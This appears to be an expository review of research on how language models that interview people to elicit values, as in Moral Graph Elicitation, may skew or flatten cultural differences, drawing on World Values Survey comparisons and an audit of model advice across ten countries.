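# Cultural skew from using language models to collect people's values

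## How a language model collects and compares people's values

Value elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state what they care about in a form that others can record and compare. Social scientists have long done this with questionnaires. Since about 2023, AI companies and research groups have also done it to help decide how a chatbot should behave where people disagree about what good behaviour is, such as what it should say to someone considering an abortion or to a parent whose child refuses to study. In several of these projects, a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to read and write) conducts the interviews, words the results and sorts them. The model is then the mediator, meaning the person or program between a participant and the record.

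*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) explains that psychological research over-represents WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) societies. Much of the online text that language models largely learn from comes from the same societies. When researchers give the models questionnaires about values, the models' answers tend to resemble those of people in WEIRD countries more than those of people elsewhere. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist even in models from Chinese developers. A model with this leaning that acts as a mediator might distort the values it collects from other people.

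Research in this area usually uses the World Values Survey (WVS) as its benchmark. The WVS repeatedly surveys national samples in dozens of countries on family, religion, authority, politics and morality. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2020, had 290 items. On the moral items, respondents rate how justifiable a behaviour such as abortion is, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always") (*GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, 2024).

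### Why developers ask the public, and why a model does the asking

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes a way of bringing public input into a model's training, is motivated by the observation that models tend to express the values of a limited part of society. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) argues on more political grounds that no one person or institution should decide for everyone how AI behaves. Low public trust is another reason to seek public input. In a survey by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies with decisions about the technology's development and use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was an early funder of this work. Its programme Democratic Inputs to AI gave ten teams $100,000 each, according to the news site The Decoder, and it supported the work used as the main example here.

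A questionnaire reaches thousands of people cheaply, but the researcher has to write the answer options in advance. An interviewer can follow up on unexpected answers, but skilled interviewers cost a lot, so samples stay small. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, illustrate what a questionnaire misses with three imaginary respondents who mark the same anti-immigration position on a scale. One has struggled to find a flat and worries about housing. Another likes his immigrant colleagues and draws his own line between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third has adopted her family's view without thinking it through. When Wuttke and colleagues had a model interview 571 people in Germany about migration, the interviews captured considerations that a full set of standard survey items missed.

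A language model also seems to interview people tolerably well. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small AI system. The AI asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and drew out roughly 65% more text. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students the experiment could have missed a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The experiment did not test whether a model and a human interviewer would record different values for the same sort of person.

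A language model can interview people at a scale that no team of human interviewers could match. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within one week.

### Moral Graph Elicitation, step by step

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). It is meant to produce an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model.

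Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues treat values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that the place is open and that it allows for an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy counts as a value, because it concerns something the person wants to honour. Such a criterion is an attentional policy, which is something a person looks for when making a choice, such as "opportunities to learn from someone older". A value is a set of attentional policies that a person uses together. MGE would therefore record three different values under "honesty" if one person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener could misread him, and a third to whether the words feel true as she says them.

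The researchers first write a scenario, a question that a user might ask a chatbot and that has no agreed answer. In the parenting scenario, a parent complains that their ten-year-old son sits at the computer and refuses to do his homework, and asks how to make him behave. A language model then derives short phrases from the scenario, called moral contexts, such as "when advising someone in distress". Every later comparison of two values holds only for a stated context. The words describing what is morally at stake therefore already come from a model at this step.

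Next, a chatbot running on GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model, asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. Suppose she answers that the boy needs discipline. GPT-4 then asks about a time when she lived by discipline herself, or about someone she admires for it, and what she paid attention to, rather than recording her answer as it stands. GPT-4 writes these questions during the conversation, so it chooses which part of her answer to pursue, and that choice can greatly change what is recorded. In Anthropic's interviews, many people began by talking about productivity at work, then talked about time with their families when asked about the hope behind it.

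When GPT-4 has enough material, it writes a values card: a title, a one-line summary and a list of attentional policies. One card from the parenting scenario, titled "Inspiring Discipline", lists policies that include role models who embody discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. In a talk on the method, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, one of its authors told listeners to ignore the title and summary, which the model generates, and look at the policies. But GPT-4 also words the policies. The participant can ask for changes until she is satisfied with the card.

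The next step is merging, or deduplication. The software looks for earlier cards with similar attentional policies, and a language model judges whether one of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that earlier card, called the canonical card, and says how well it represents her. The canonical card stands for everyone whose card the software has merged into it.

The cards alone don't show which value should guide a chatbot, so MGE also collects comparisons. A language model groups values that could be wiser or less wise versions of one another and proposes upgrades, which are moves from one value to another that people might judge a gain in wisdom. For each upgrade, GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who makes the move. In the parenting case, the person goes from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", a card about spotting a genuine interest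 and guiding someone towards it. GPT-4 first stated that both values were about achievement and personal growth. It then had the character realise that curiosity can drive growth better than discipline alone. Finally, it reinterpreted the old policies, so that the character also looks for role models among curious people.

Each participant reads three such stories, which the software selects for their closeness to her own value, and votes on whether the character became wiser. Value A counts as wiser than value B in a context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A makes clear what mattered in B or balances it with other concerns. Where most voters agree, the software draws an arrow. The American participants' votes produced an arrow from discipline to curiosity, but none between curiosity and a healthy family environment, which they saw as separate goods.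 Parents in some other countries might reject the first arrow or want it reversed.

The result is the moral graph, with values as points and arrows towards the wiser ones. Formally, MGE is a function that takes scenarios *S* and users *U* and returns contexts *C*, values *V* and edges *E*, the last being the arrows:

MGE: (*S*, *U*) → (*C*, *V*, *E*)

To find the leading value in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages for search engines by the links pointing to them. It passes support along the arrows, so if some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's score, even though the people who cast them may never have seen D.

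Participants can correct some of the model's choices by objecting to a phrase on their card or voting no on a story they find implausible. But they do not see the questions GPT-4 did not ask or the upgrades for which it wrote no story. They can approve or reject the upgrades they are shown, but they cannot propose others.

### The 2023 trial and what came after

The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind MGE, tried the procedure in 2023 on 500 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding paid study participants. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately contentious scenarios: the homework question, a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 ran the interviews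 and wrote the upgrade stories, and a language model was also prompted to make the other automated judgements. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. After merging, the graph held 85 values and 100 arrows, so each value came from nearly six participants on average.

The two published accounts of the run differ in some details. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), written before the method had its present name, lists four possible votes, including that the move was a loss of wisdom, while the 2024 paper lists only yes, no and not sure. The 2023 report also has a stricter rule for arrows, dropping any that a substantial minority would reverse. It reports 71 candidate arrows with enough votes, two of which were removed as contentious. Anyone who wants to repeat the procedure should work from the code that the institute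 released.

The institute emphasized the agreement between Republicans and Democrats. It argued that surveys such as the WVS exaggerate disagreement because they record whether people think we rely too much on science and too little on faith, but not what science or faith protects in their lives. The institute may be right, but Republicans and Democrats live in one country, and in the trial they all spoke with the same interviewer, so their agreement is weak evidence that people in different countries would agree.

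Klingefjord and colleagues sampled only Americans because of cost, and they write that it remains to be seen how well the procedure works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They also concede that model bias could affect the upgrade stories, since GPT-4 has to make each transition plausible, and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway a voter. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations.

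No later run with participants outside the United States appears in the public record. The 2023 report announced a global run with 100 scenarios, for which the Meaning Alignment Institute still needed $50,000. The institute's list of research projects describes a large-scale *synthetic* moral graph, and Klingefjord's grant proposal *Wise AI*, which raised $5,550, also names synthetic data as the next step. A synthetic graph may be useful for training a model, but it gives no evidence about how people in Lagos or Abu Dhabi would fare in the interview. The institute's posts up to February 2026 include no announcement of a second sample of people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all three people who proposed MGE, still cites only the American sample and lists as an open question whether such methods can capture the values of larger and more diverse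 populations.

Claude conducted Anthropic's 81,000 interviews with people in multiple countries, asking what they hoped and feared from AI, and then sorted the answers into categories. This was not moral graph elicitation (MGE), because participants did not approve values cards or vote on whether one value was an upgrade of another.

### Skew and flattening

A language model that records values across cultures can skew them, flatten them, or both. Skew is a shift of the recorded values in one cultural direction, compared with what another mediator would have recorded from the same people. Flattening is a loss of differences between people or groups in the record, whether or not it favours one direction.

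Skew and flattening can occur separately or together. Suppose human interviewers place parents in two countries on a ten-point scale from discipline to curiosity, and the averages are 3 and 7. If a model interviewing the same parents recorded averages of 5 and 9, that would be skew without flattening, because both groups would move two points towards curiosity and the gap between them would stay the same. If it recorded 5 and 5, that would be flattening without skew, because the combined average would stay the same but the difference between the countries would disappear. Averages of 8 and 8 would show both skew and flattening.

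Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared a model's own civic and moral judgements in several languages with survey data from the corresponding populations. The model's answers varied with the language, but the variation did not preserve the differences between nations, which is close to flattening. The effect could be smaller when a model interviews people, because the people supply the content of the answers.

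Skew is defined relative to another mediator because no mediator is neutral. Human interviewers have a culture too. Edelman and colleagues observe that when a method elicits preferences, its choice of questions inevitably carries assumptions about what is worth caring about. The same surely holds for values. So nobody can detect skew from a finished record alone, since a graph full of curiosity and self-expression may accurately describe people who prize both.

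A mediator may change a person's values as well as the record of them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants wrote advice on a moral dilemma and filled in a questionnaire about their values, then discussed a second dilemma with a language model. Their priorities temporarily shifted towards personal concerns. If an elicitation interview has a similar effect, a participant could sincerely approve a card that she would not have recognised as her own values an hour earlier.

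### Four sources of cultural tilt

A moral graph can lean towards one culture for reasons unrelated to the interviewer. Here, "tilt" means any lean towards one culture, and "skew" means the part of the tilt that would change if someone else did the mediating. The model can introduce skew when it words a question, card, context or story, judges two cards to be the same, or picks out possible upgrades.

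Recruitment is a separate source of skew, and often a large one. Even a perfect interviewer who speaks only with Americans will produce a graph of American values. OpenAI's 2025 exercise included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, but about a third lived in the US and all had to read English. Anthropic's sample was less global than it looks, since nearly half of the interviews came from North America and Western Europe, roughly 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa, and all the respondents already used Claude.

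The question format can also skew results through its assumptions about people. MGE looks for values in an individual's own meaningful choices and treats rules and slogans as expressions of something more personal. In the 2023 report's example, if a participant says the chatbot should send the girl to her local religious leader, the method looks for the reason behind the rule, perhaps that she should have wise mentors in her life. That will be a fair reading for many people, but for someone who thinks the religious leader has authority over the question, the rule itself may be the value, and "wise mentors" leaves out the authority that mattered to them. A human interviewer following the same instructions would make the same translation, so replacing the model would not remove this skew. The scenarios also carry assumptions, and a question about the Capitol riot means much less in Jakarta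 than in Washington.

The final step is using the results. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes that emerged from public input, deferred others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. A model that interpreted OpenAI's existing rules also processed the proposals, and the company notes that using a different model could change the results. In MGE, the ranking is the decisive step. Under one of the two training schemes that Klingefjord and colleagues sketch, developers would retrieve only the top-ranked value for each context and score a chatbot's answers against it. The second-ranked value would remain visible in the graph, with its supporters on record, but would not affect what the chatbot says.

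## Whose survey answers language models resemble

Researchers compare a language model with national populations by giving it questions from a survey already run in many countries, then measuring which population's answers are closest to the model's. A model can answer the same question differently each time, because it draws each word from a range of likely ones. Researchers therefore usually ask each question many times and use the average or spread of the answers, as they would for a sample of people.

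### The founding study

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, objected to AI researchers' habit of comparing models with "humans" without specifying which humans. They asked GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, the questions from the seventh wave of the WVS, which after cleaning held the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, roughly the size of a national sample, and kept 262 variables for analysis. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such studies, lists the model as GPT-3.5.

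Across all variables combined, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

Atari and colleagues found that the farther a nation is culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resemble those of its people. The correlation, −.70, is the study's best-known figure and is based on the 49 nations covered by an existing index of cultural distance from the US. To measure resemblance, they correlated each nation's average answers with GPT's across the variables. A nation's score is high when its people and GPT give high answers to the same questions and low answers to the same questions.

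A correlation of −1 would mean that similarity fell in a perfectly straight line as distance grew, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. Squaring −.70 gives 0.49, so cultural distance from the US accounts for about half of the variation among nations in how well GPT matched them. The similarity scores are themselves correlations, so constant gaps don't affect them. If GPT rated every behaviour in the survey exactly two points more justifiable than Pakistanis did, its similarity score for Pakistan would still be perfect.

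The result held when Atari and colleagues used ranks instead of raw values (−.72) and when they accounted for similarities between neighbouring countries. GPT's similarity to a nation also correlated positively with the nation's score on the UN's Human Development Index (.85), its income per person (.85) and the share of its people online (.69). The correlations with development and income are stronger than the one with cultural distance, which suggests that "Western" may not be the best word for the nations GPT resembles.

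*Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 64 countries and territories. It tested each WEIRD characteristic (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) separately, and all five were associated with a closer match. In a regression that included all five, only being Western and being rich still predicted a closer match, and wealth was the stronger predictor. The model represented the populations of East Asia and Russia fairly well. A team that checks for skew by adding a sample from Japan or South Korea could therefore find little wrong and still misrecord the values of people in poorer countries.

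Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the WEIRD origin of the training text. Qi and colleagues could explain only part of the pattern this way. A country's internet freedom accounted for some of it, but the share of its population online did not. They suggest that a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers, may also contribute.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tasks from cross-cultural psychology. One was the triad task, in which a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair "hair" with "beard" because they belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair "hair" with "shampoo" because shampoo is for washing hair. Over 1,100 runs with 20 triads, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and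 Ireland.

The other task asks people to complete sentences that begin "I am". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, while people elsewhere more often name social roles and family ties. Atari and colleagues asked GPT how an average person, rather than GPT itself, might complete the sentences. It mostly listed personal traits, which was wrong for most of the world.

### Later studies and newer models

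GPT-3.5 is an old model and may have leaned unusually far towards WEIRD countries. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave five models WVS questions on stereotypes, trust and immigration. GPT-3.5 leaned most towards WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, an open model built for many languages, leaned least. GPT-4, which conducted the interviews in the MGE trial, leaned less than GPT-3.5. But the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters, such as agreeing that a husband should always know where his wife is. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM also judged which answers conflicted with the charters, and the researchers checked these judgements by hand and found them 91% accurate.

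Newer models track national differences better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the moral judgements of many earlier or smaller models had almost no correlation with people's, or a negative one, while those of advanced models trained to follow instructions matched people's much more closely. Even these models matched people in WEIRD nations best.

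Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. They avoided the WVS, partly because current models have probably met its questions and published results in training. Instead they put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, the closeness of a person *p* to a model *m* was

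*A* = 1 − |*a*ₚ − *a*ₘ| / *R*

where *a*ₚ is the person's answer, *a*ₘ is the model's most frequent answer and *R* is the number of answer options. On a five-point question, a person who answers 2 and a model that answers 4 score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaged over all people and the questions that every model answered, the score ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The models' answers were closer to those of Europeans who were richer, better educated and from more western countries. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in closeness as 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more than either. So the skew exists within countries as well as between them, and a model's answers may be closer to those of a professor in Warsaw than to those of a farmer nearby.

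The skew may also affect Americans unequally, even though models supposedly resemble them most. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and compared the ratings with those of a representative American sample. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. This pattern resembles that of American liberals.

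For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Kirgis compared the models with only one human sample, which was entirely American, so his results do not show whether models are closer to WEIRD societies than to others. They suggest, however, that a GPT-4 interviewer could bias the record against conservative participants in a trial with only American participants, like the one for MGE.

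In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the moral norms of 48 nations and compared the estimates with survey answers from 90,802 people. The estimates were more accurate for Western societies than for others, and were especially stereotyped for people in the Middle East. The preprint, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that GPT models overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity.

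Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map to test four models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The map condenses ten WVS indicators into two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. When the models were asked about "a population of adults" with no country named, their answers lay on average 0.49 to 0.62 map units from the surveyed positions of 40 countries, depending on the model. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so guessing the centre for every country would have been closer on average than any of the four models.

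When Daryani and colleagues named the country, the models came much closer, though three of the four still placed countries too far towards self-expression. The largest errors were mostly in East and Southeast Asia, and the smallest was for Iran. This does not match the findings of Zewail and colleagues, or the good fit that Qi and colleagues found for East Asia. Which populations a model misrepresents most seems to depend on the model, the questionnaire and whether the model is answering or estimating, so one published ranking of countries is a poor guide to where an elicitation will go wrong.

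### Evidence of flattening

Vicario and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, flattened the differences between countries unevenly. They asked it 13 questions about how justifiable certain acts are, in the languages used for each country's survey interviews. They then calculated the distance between every pair of countries, once from the survey answers and once from the model's.

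The distances between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. Vicario and colleagues call this selective compression. It came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers in all languages clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. Those answers were therefore both skewed toward WEIRD countries and less varied than the survey answers. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error for non-WEIRD countries. One passage describes the model as stricter than their populations, but the paper's survey data show that WEIRD populations are more accepting, so answers close to theirs should be more permissive.

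By contrast, the model condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost everywhere, and more strongly than people did. On political violence, which people in nearly all countries reject, its answers varied more between countries than the survey answers did. Using a model to collect people's values could therefore understate how much people differ over divorce and exaggerate how much they differ over political violence. Averaging over all topics would hide both errors.

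*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different kind of flattening, in which models placed all countries near the middle of the scales rather than near a Western position. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave several models a moral foundations questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts and also found that they failed to represent the differences between cultures. Daryani and colleagues found much less flattening, with compression in only three of eight combinations of model and map axis. It was strongest in Claude Opus 4.8, which spread countries along the traditional–secular axis only 65% as widely as the surveys did. Daryani's team used newer models and asked for the full distribution of a named population's answers, which probably gives a model its best chance of distinguishing countries.

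Using language models to collect people's values may distort differences between individuals more than it distorts country averages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with representative samples of people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' answers varied little in almost every language. A model with such a narrow range of answers could get a country's average right and still make its people look too much alike.

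### How wording and order move the answers

All these results assume that a model's survey answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five leading models with 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options and had the models reply with either a number or the text of the option. These changes don't affect a question's meaning, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

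Khan and colleagues also re-examined a published finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued human lives differently by nationality. When GPT-4o had to choose between two countries, they found a similar hierarchy. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. They caution that their experiments were limited too, and that their results do not make survey tests of models fundamentally invalid.

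Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten WVS questions to 12 models under 30 versions of the instruction, in a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone. Tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on their version of the cultural map, about as far as some countries lie from one another. For each model and question they also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

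NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the variation across repeated runs of the same prompt, σ_prompt is the variation across versions of the instruction, and σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

This is a serious problem for claims that one model is more Dutch than another, because the noise can be larger than the differences between models. But σ_culture measures the spread among models, so the ratio does not show whether models as a group differ from people in most countries. Nguyen and Ahmad's results were consistent on that question. All ten models they could place on the map under the neutral tone fell in its self-expressive half, and the other two tones pushed models further that way on average. The direction of the lean is therefore much better established than any model's exact position.

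The remaining two models had no position because they refused some of the questions, and one of them refused those on homosexuality and abortion. Newer models also refuse questions. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the time, and the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them controversial or about specific institutions. Survey comparisons may therefore be missing some of the questions on which cultures differ most. Interviews also use free text, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that a model's free-text answers can differ from the ones it gives when it has to pick an option.

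### Whether models resemble any human group

Some researchers doubt that models resemble WEIRD people. Qi and colleagues cite Boelaert and colleagues (2024), who argue that models' answer patterns match no human group.

The data in *Which Humans?* partly support this. As a check, Atari and colleagues used principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few dimensions along which the answers differ most. The first two dimensions, which covered about a third of the variation, gave results similar to the earlier analysis. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier among the nations. Atari and colleagues conclude that GPT is unlike any human population, but that the populations closest to it are WEIRD. A model's answers can therefore be closest to those of Americans without matching American values.

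Khan and colleagues found a wider gap. They prompted models to answer as people from particular countries and compared the answers with those of real people in 15 countries. With one prompt, the average distance between models and people was 6.1 times the average distance between people of different countries. With a prompt optimised on some of the human answers, it was still 1.9 times as large. On average, then, people from another country were a better guide to a country's answers than a model prompted to answer as someone from that country.

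Part of this gap may be an artefact. A country's average can fall anywhere on a four-point scale, while a model set to give its most likely answer mostly returns whole numbers, which tends to put it further from every average. This may partly explain why Daryani and colleagues, who asked for distributions of answers, found newer models fairly close to named countries. They also compared positions on two summary axes, which can hide mismatches on individual questions.

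The choice of questionnaire also matters. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites Masoud and colleagues (2025), who gave GPT-4 a survey based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. They found that its answers matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones, which conflicts with the idea that GPT-4 has one consistent American outlook.

Most of this evidence suggests that models' default answers on the WVS and similar surveys are usually closer to those of rich, Western and educated people than to those of others, but they may not be close to anyone's. Someone judging an elicitation should therefore not look only for American values in the record, because the model might also pull Americans towards positions that few of them hold, such as an unusually low regard for loyalty.

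### Answering a survey and recording someone else's answers

A language model answers a survey with its own values, but in an interview it records the participant's, so its own need not appear in the record. Applying survey findings to interviews therefore assumes that the model's outlook influences the record when it asks follow-up questions, writes cards and judges which cards are alike.

A simple formula shows what this assumption involves. Let *s* be the position that a participant would convey to an ideal listener, *d* the model's default position and *r* the position that ends up in the record. If the record is a mixture of the two, then

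*r* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w* *d*

where *w* is the weight of the model's default. Take again the scale from discipline to curiosity, on which parents in two countries average 3 and 7. If the model's default is 7 and *w* is 0.25, the record shows averages of 4 and 7. The parents in the first country have moved a point towards curiosity, which is skew, and the gap between the countries has shrunk from four points to three, which is flattening. If *w* is zero, the record is accurate whatever the model would answer for itself.

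Most of the studies above estimate *d*, but none estimates *w*, which probably varies between steps of an elicitation. It might be larger when a participant says little or speaks ambiguously, because the model has more to fill in, and smaller when she can correct the card.

Even the estimates of *d* may not carry over from a questionnaire to an interview. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models' moral profiles changed with the language of the questionnaire. It treats the questionnaire answers as a complementary diagnostic and relies on the models' decisions for evidence of their moral orientation.

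A model might also fill gaps with its picture of the participant's group instead of its own default. In the tests by Daryani and colleagues, naming a country reduced the models' average distance from that country's surveyed position to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. These models therefore have far more information about other societies than their default answers show. An interviewing model that can tell where a participant lives might use that information to understand her better, or it might equally attribute to her what it expects of people from her country. The findings of Zewail and colleagues suggest that such expectations are least accurate outside the West. If the model did this, *d* would differ from group to group, and the record could exaggerate the differences between cultures instead of shrinking them.

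## Choosing and instructing the model

Before the first interview, a team has to choose a model, the language of the conversation and what to tell the model about the participant. These choices might reduce the Western lean in a model's default answers, or they might replace it with another distortion. The evidence on this comes from related tasks, in which models give advice or answer values surveys.

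### An audit of advice for ten countries

Giving advice resembles interviewing more than answering a survey does, because the model responds to another person's situation. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a woman six months into her marriage writes that her husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?" The imaginary users came from Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany, the United States and Japan. The paper gives the number of languages as seven, but its tables list nine, including English.

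A model could adapt its advice to the language of the prompt or to the user's stated country. To separate the two, Jeripity Venkata used four conditions and, in two of them, added a sentence such as "I am from India".

| Prompt language | Country stated | Average score of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 4.23 |
| Local | No | 3.94 |
| Local | Yes | 3.74 |
| English | Yes | 3.71 |

The scores run from 1, for strongly collectivist advice that puts family or community first, to 5, for strongly individualist advice. The last two conditions both state the country, so the difference between them shows the effect of the language. An English prompt with no country is the same for everyone, so Jeripity Venkata ran that condition once and scored the responses as advice to an American. It produced 30 responses, and the other three conditions produced 810 across the remaining nine countries,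 for a total of 840.

Two further models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response, and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. To compare the advice with local values, the audit paired each dilemma with one WVS item and rescaled the country's average answer to that item, *x*, to run from 1 to 5:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (*x* − *x*ₘᵢₙ) / (*x*ₘₐₓ − *x*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *x*ₘᵢₙ and *x*ₘₐₓ are the ends of the item's answer scale. The gap is the advice score minus the anchor. In the paper's example, a model's advice to the Indian wife scores 3.9 and the Indian anchor is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the advice is more individualist than the local population.

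On average, the models' advice was more individualist than the anchors, with a gap of +0.76. The gap was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85), and India's was +0.82. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The advice was most individualist relative to the anchors on women's careers and arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, it was more deferential than the anchors (−0.26), perhaps because professional guidance in the training text tends to advise caution.

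### What the audit can support

These gaps are less informative than they seem, because most of the anchors measure something other than what their labels describe. According to the item list in the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, the audit's anchor for attitudes to women's careers (question 75) is about confidence in universities, and its anchor for disobeying parents, managers and doctors (question 71) is about confidence in the government. The "divorce" item asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and the "obedience" item asks whether men make better business executives than women. Only the item on the importance of religion matches its label. The wording in the survey's master questionnaire confirms this.

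The worked example also conflicts with the paper's own table, which gives India 1.00 on that item and would make the gap +2.90. The example's figure of 2.08 is India's average across all five items. Under the formula, Japan's anchor of 5.00 on respect for authority would require every respondent to call greater respect a bad thing. In the World Values Survey data, 80.6% did, which gives an anchor of about 4.6. The published anchors may instead be scaled from the lowest national average to the highest.

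So Nigeria's +1.85 doesn't measure how far the advice departs from what Nigerians think about marriage or family duty. The −0.26 doesn't show that the models are more deferential at work than people are, because it compares advice about a manager with trust in the government. The country gaps also come more from the anchors than from the advice. The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users similar advice, which scored 3.91 and 3.68 when averaged over the three conditions, while the anchors for the same dilemmas average 2.05 and 4.11. Advice for Indian users scored lower, at 3.04.

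Comparing conditions is more useful, because a country's anchors are the same in every condition and cancel out. Stating the country made the advice less individualist on average, and stating it in English worked as well as stating it in the local language. Nigeria is the clearest example because all its prompts were in English, and its score fell from 4.17 to about 3.78 when the user mentioned the country. But the advice to Brazilians in Portuguese became slightly more individualist when they named Brazil (from 4.10 to 4.27).

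Using the local language without stating a country also lowered the average, but much of the drop came from Hindi, which scored 3.15. The other seven local languages averaged 4.01, not far below the English baseline. With the country stated, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. Both differences are small, and neither would clearly remain statistically significant after correcting for testing three models. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

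The scoring is another weakness. The two judges' scores correlated at only *r* = 0.575, so each explains about a third of the variation in the other, and no person checked them. Jeripity Venkata notes that the judges may share the individualist bias of the models they scored. The judges were also told the user's country, which could have influenced them, though one accidental check suggests that this mattered little. The English prompt that named no country was identical for Nigerians and Americans, and its replies scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American.

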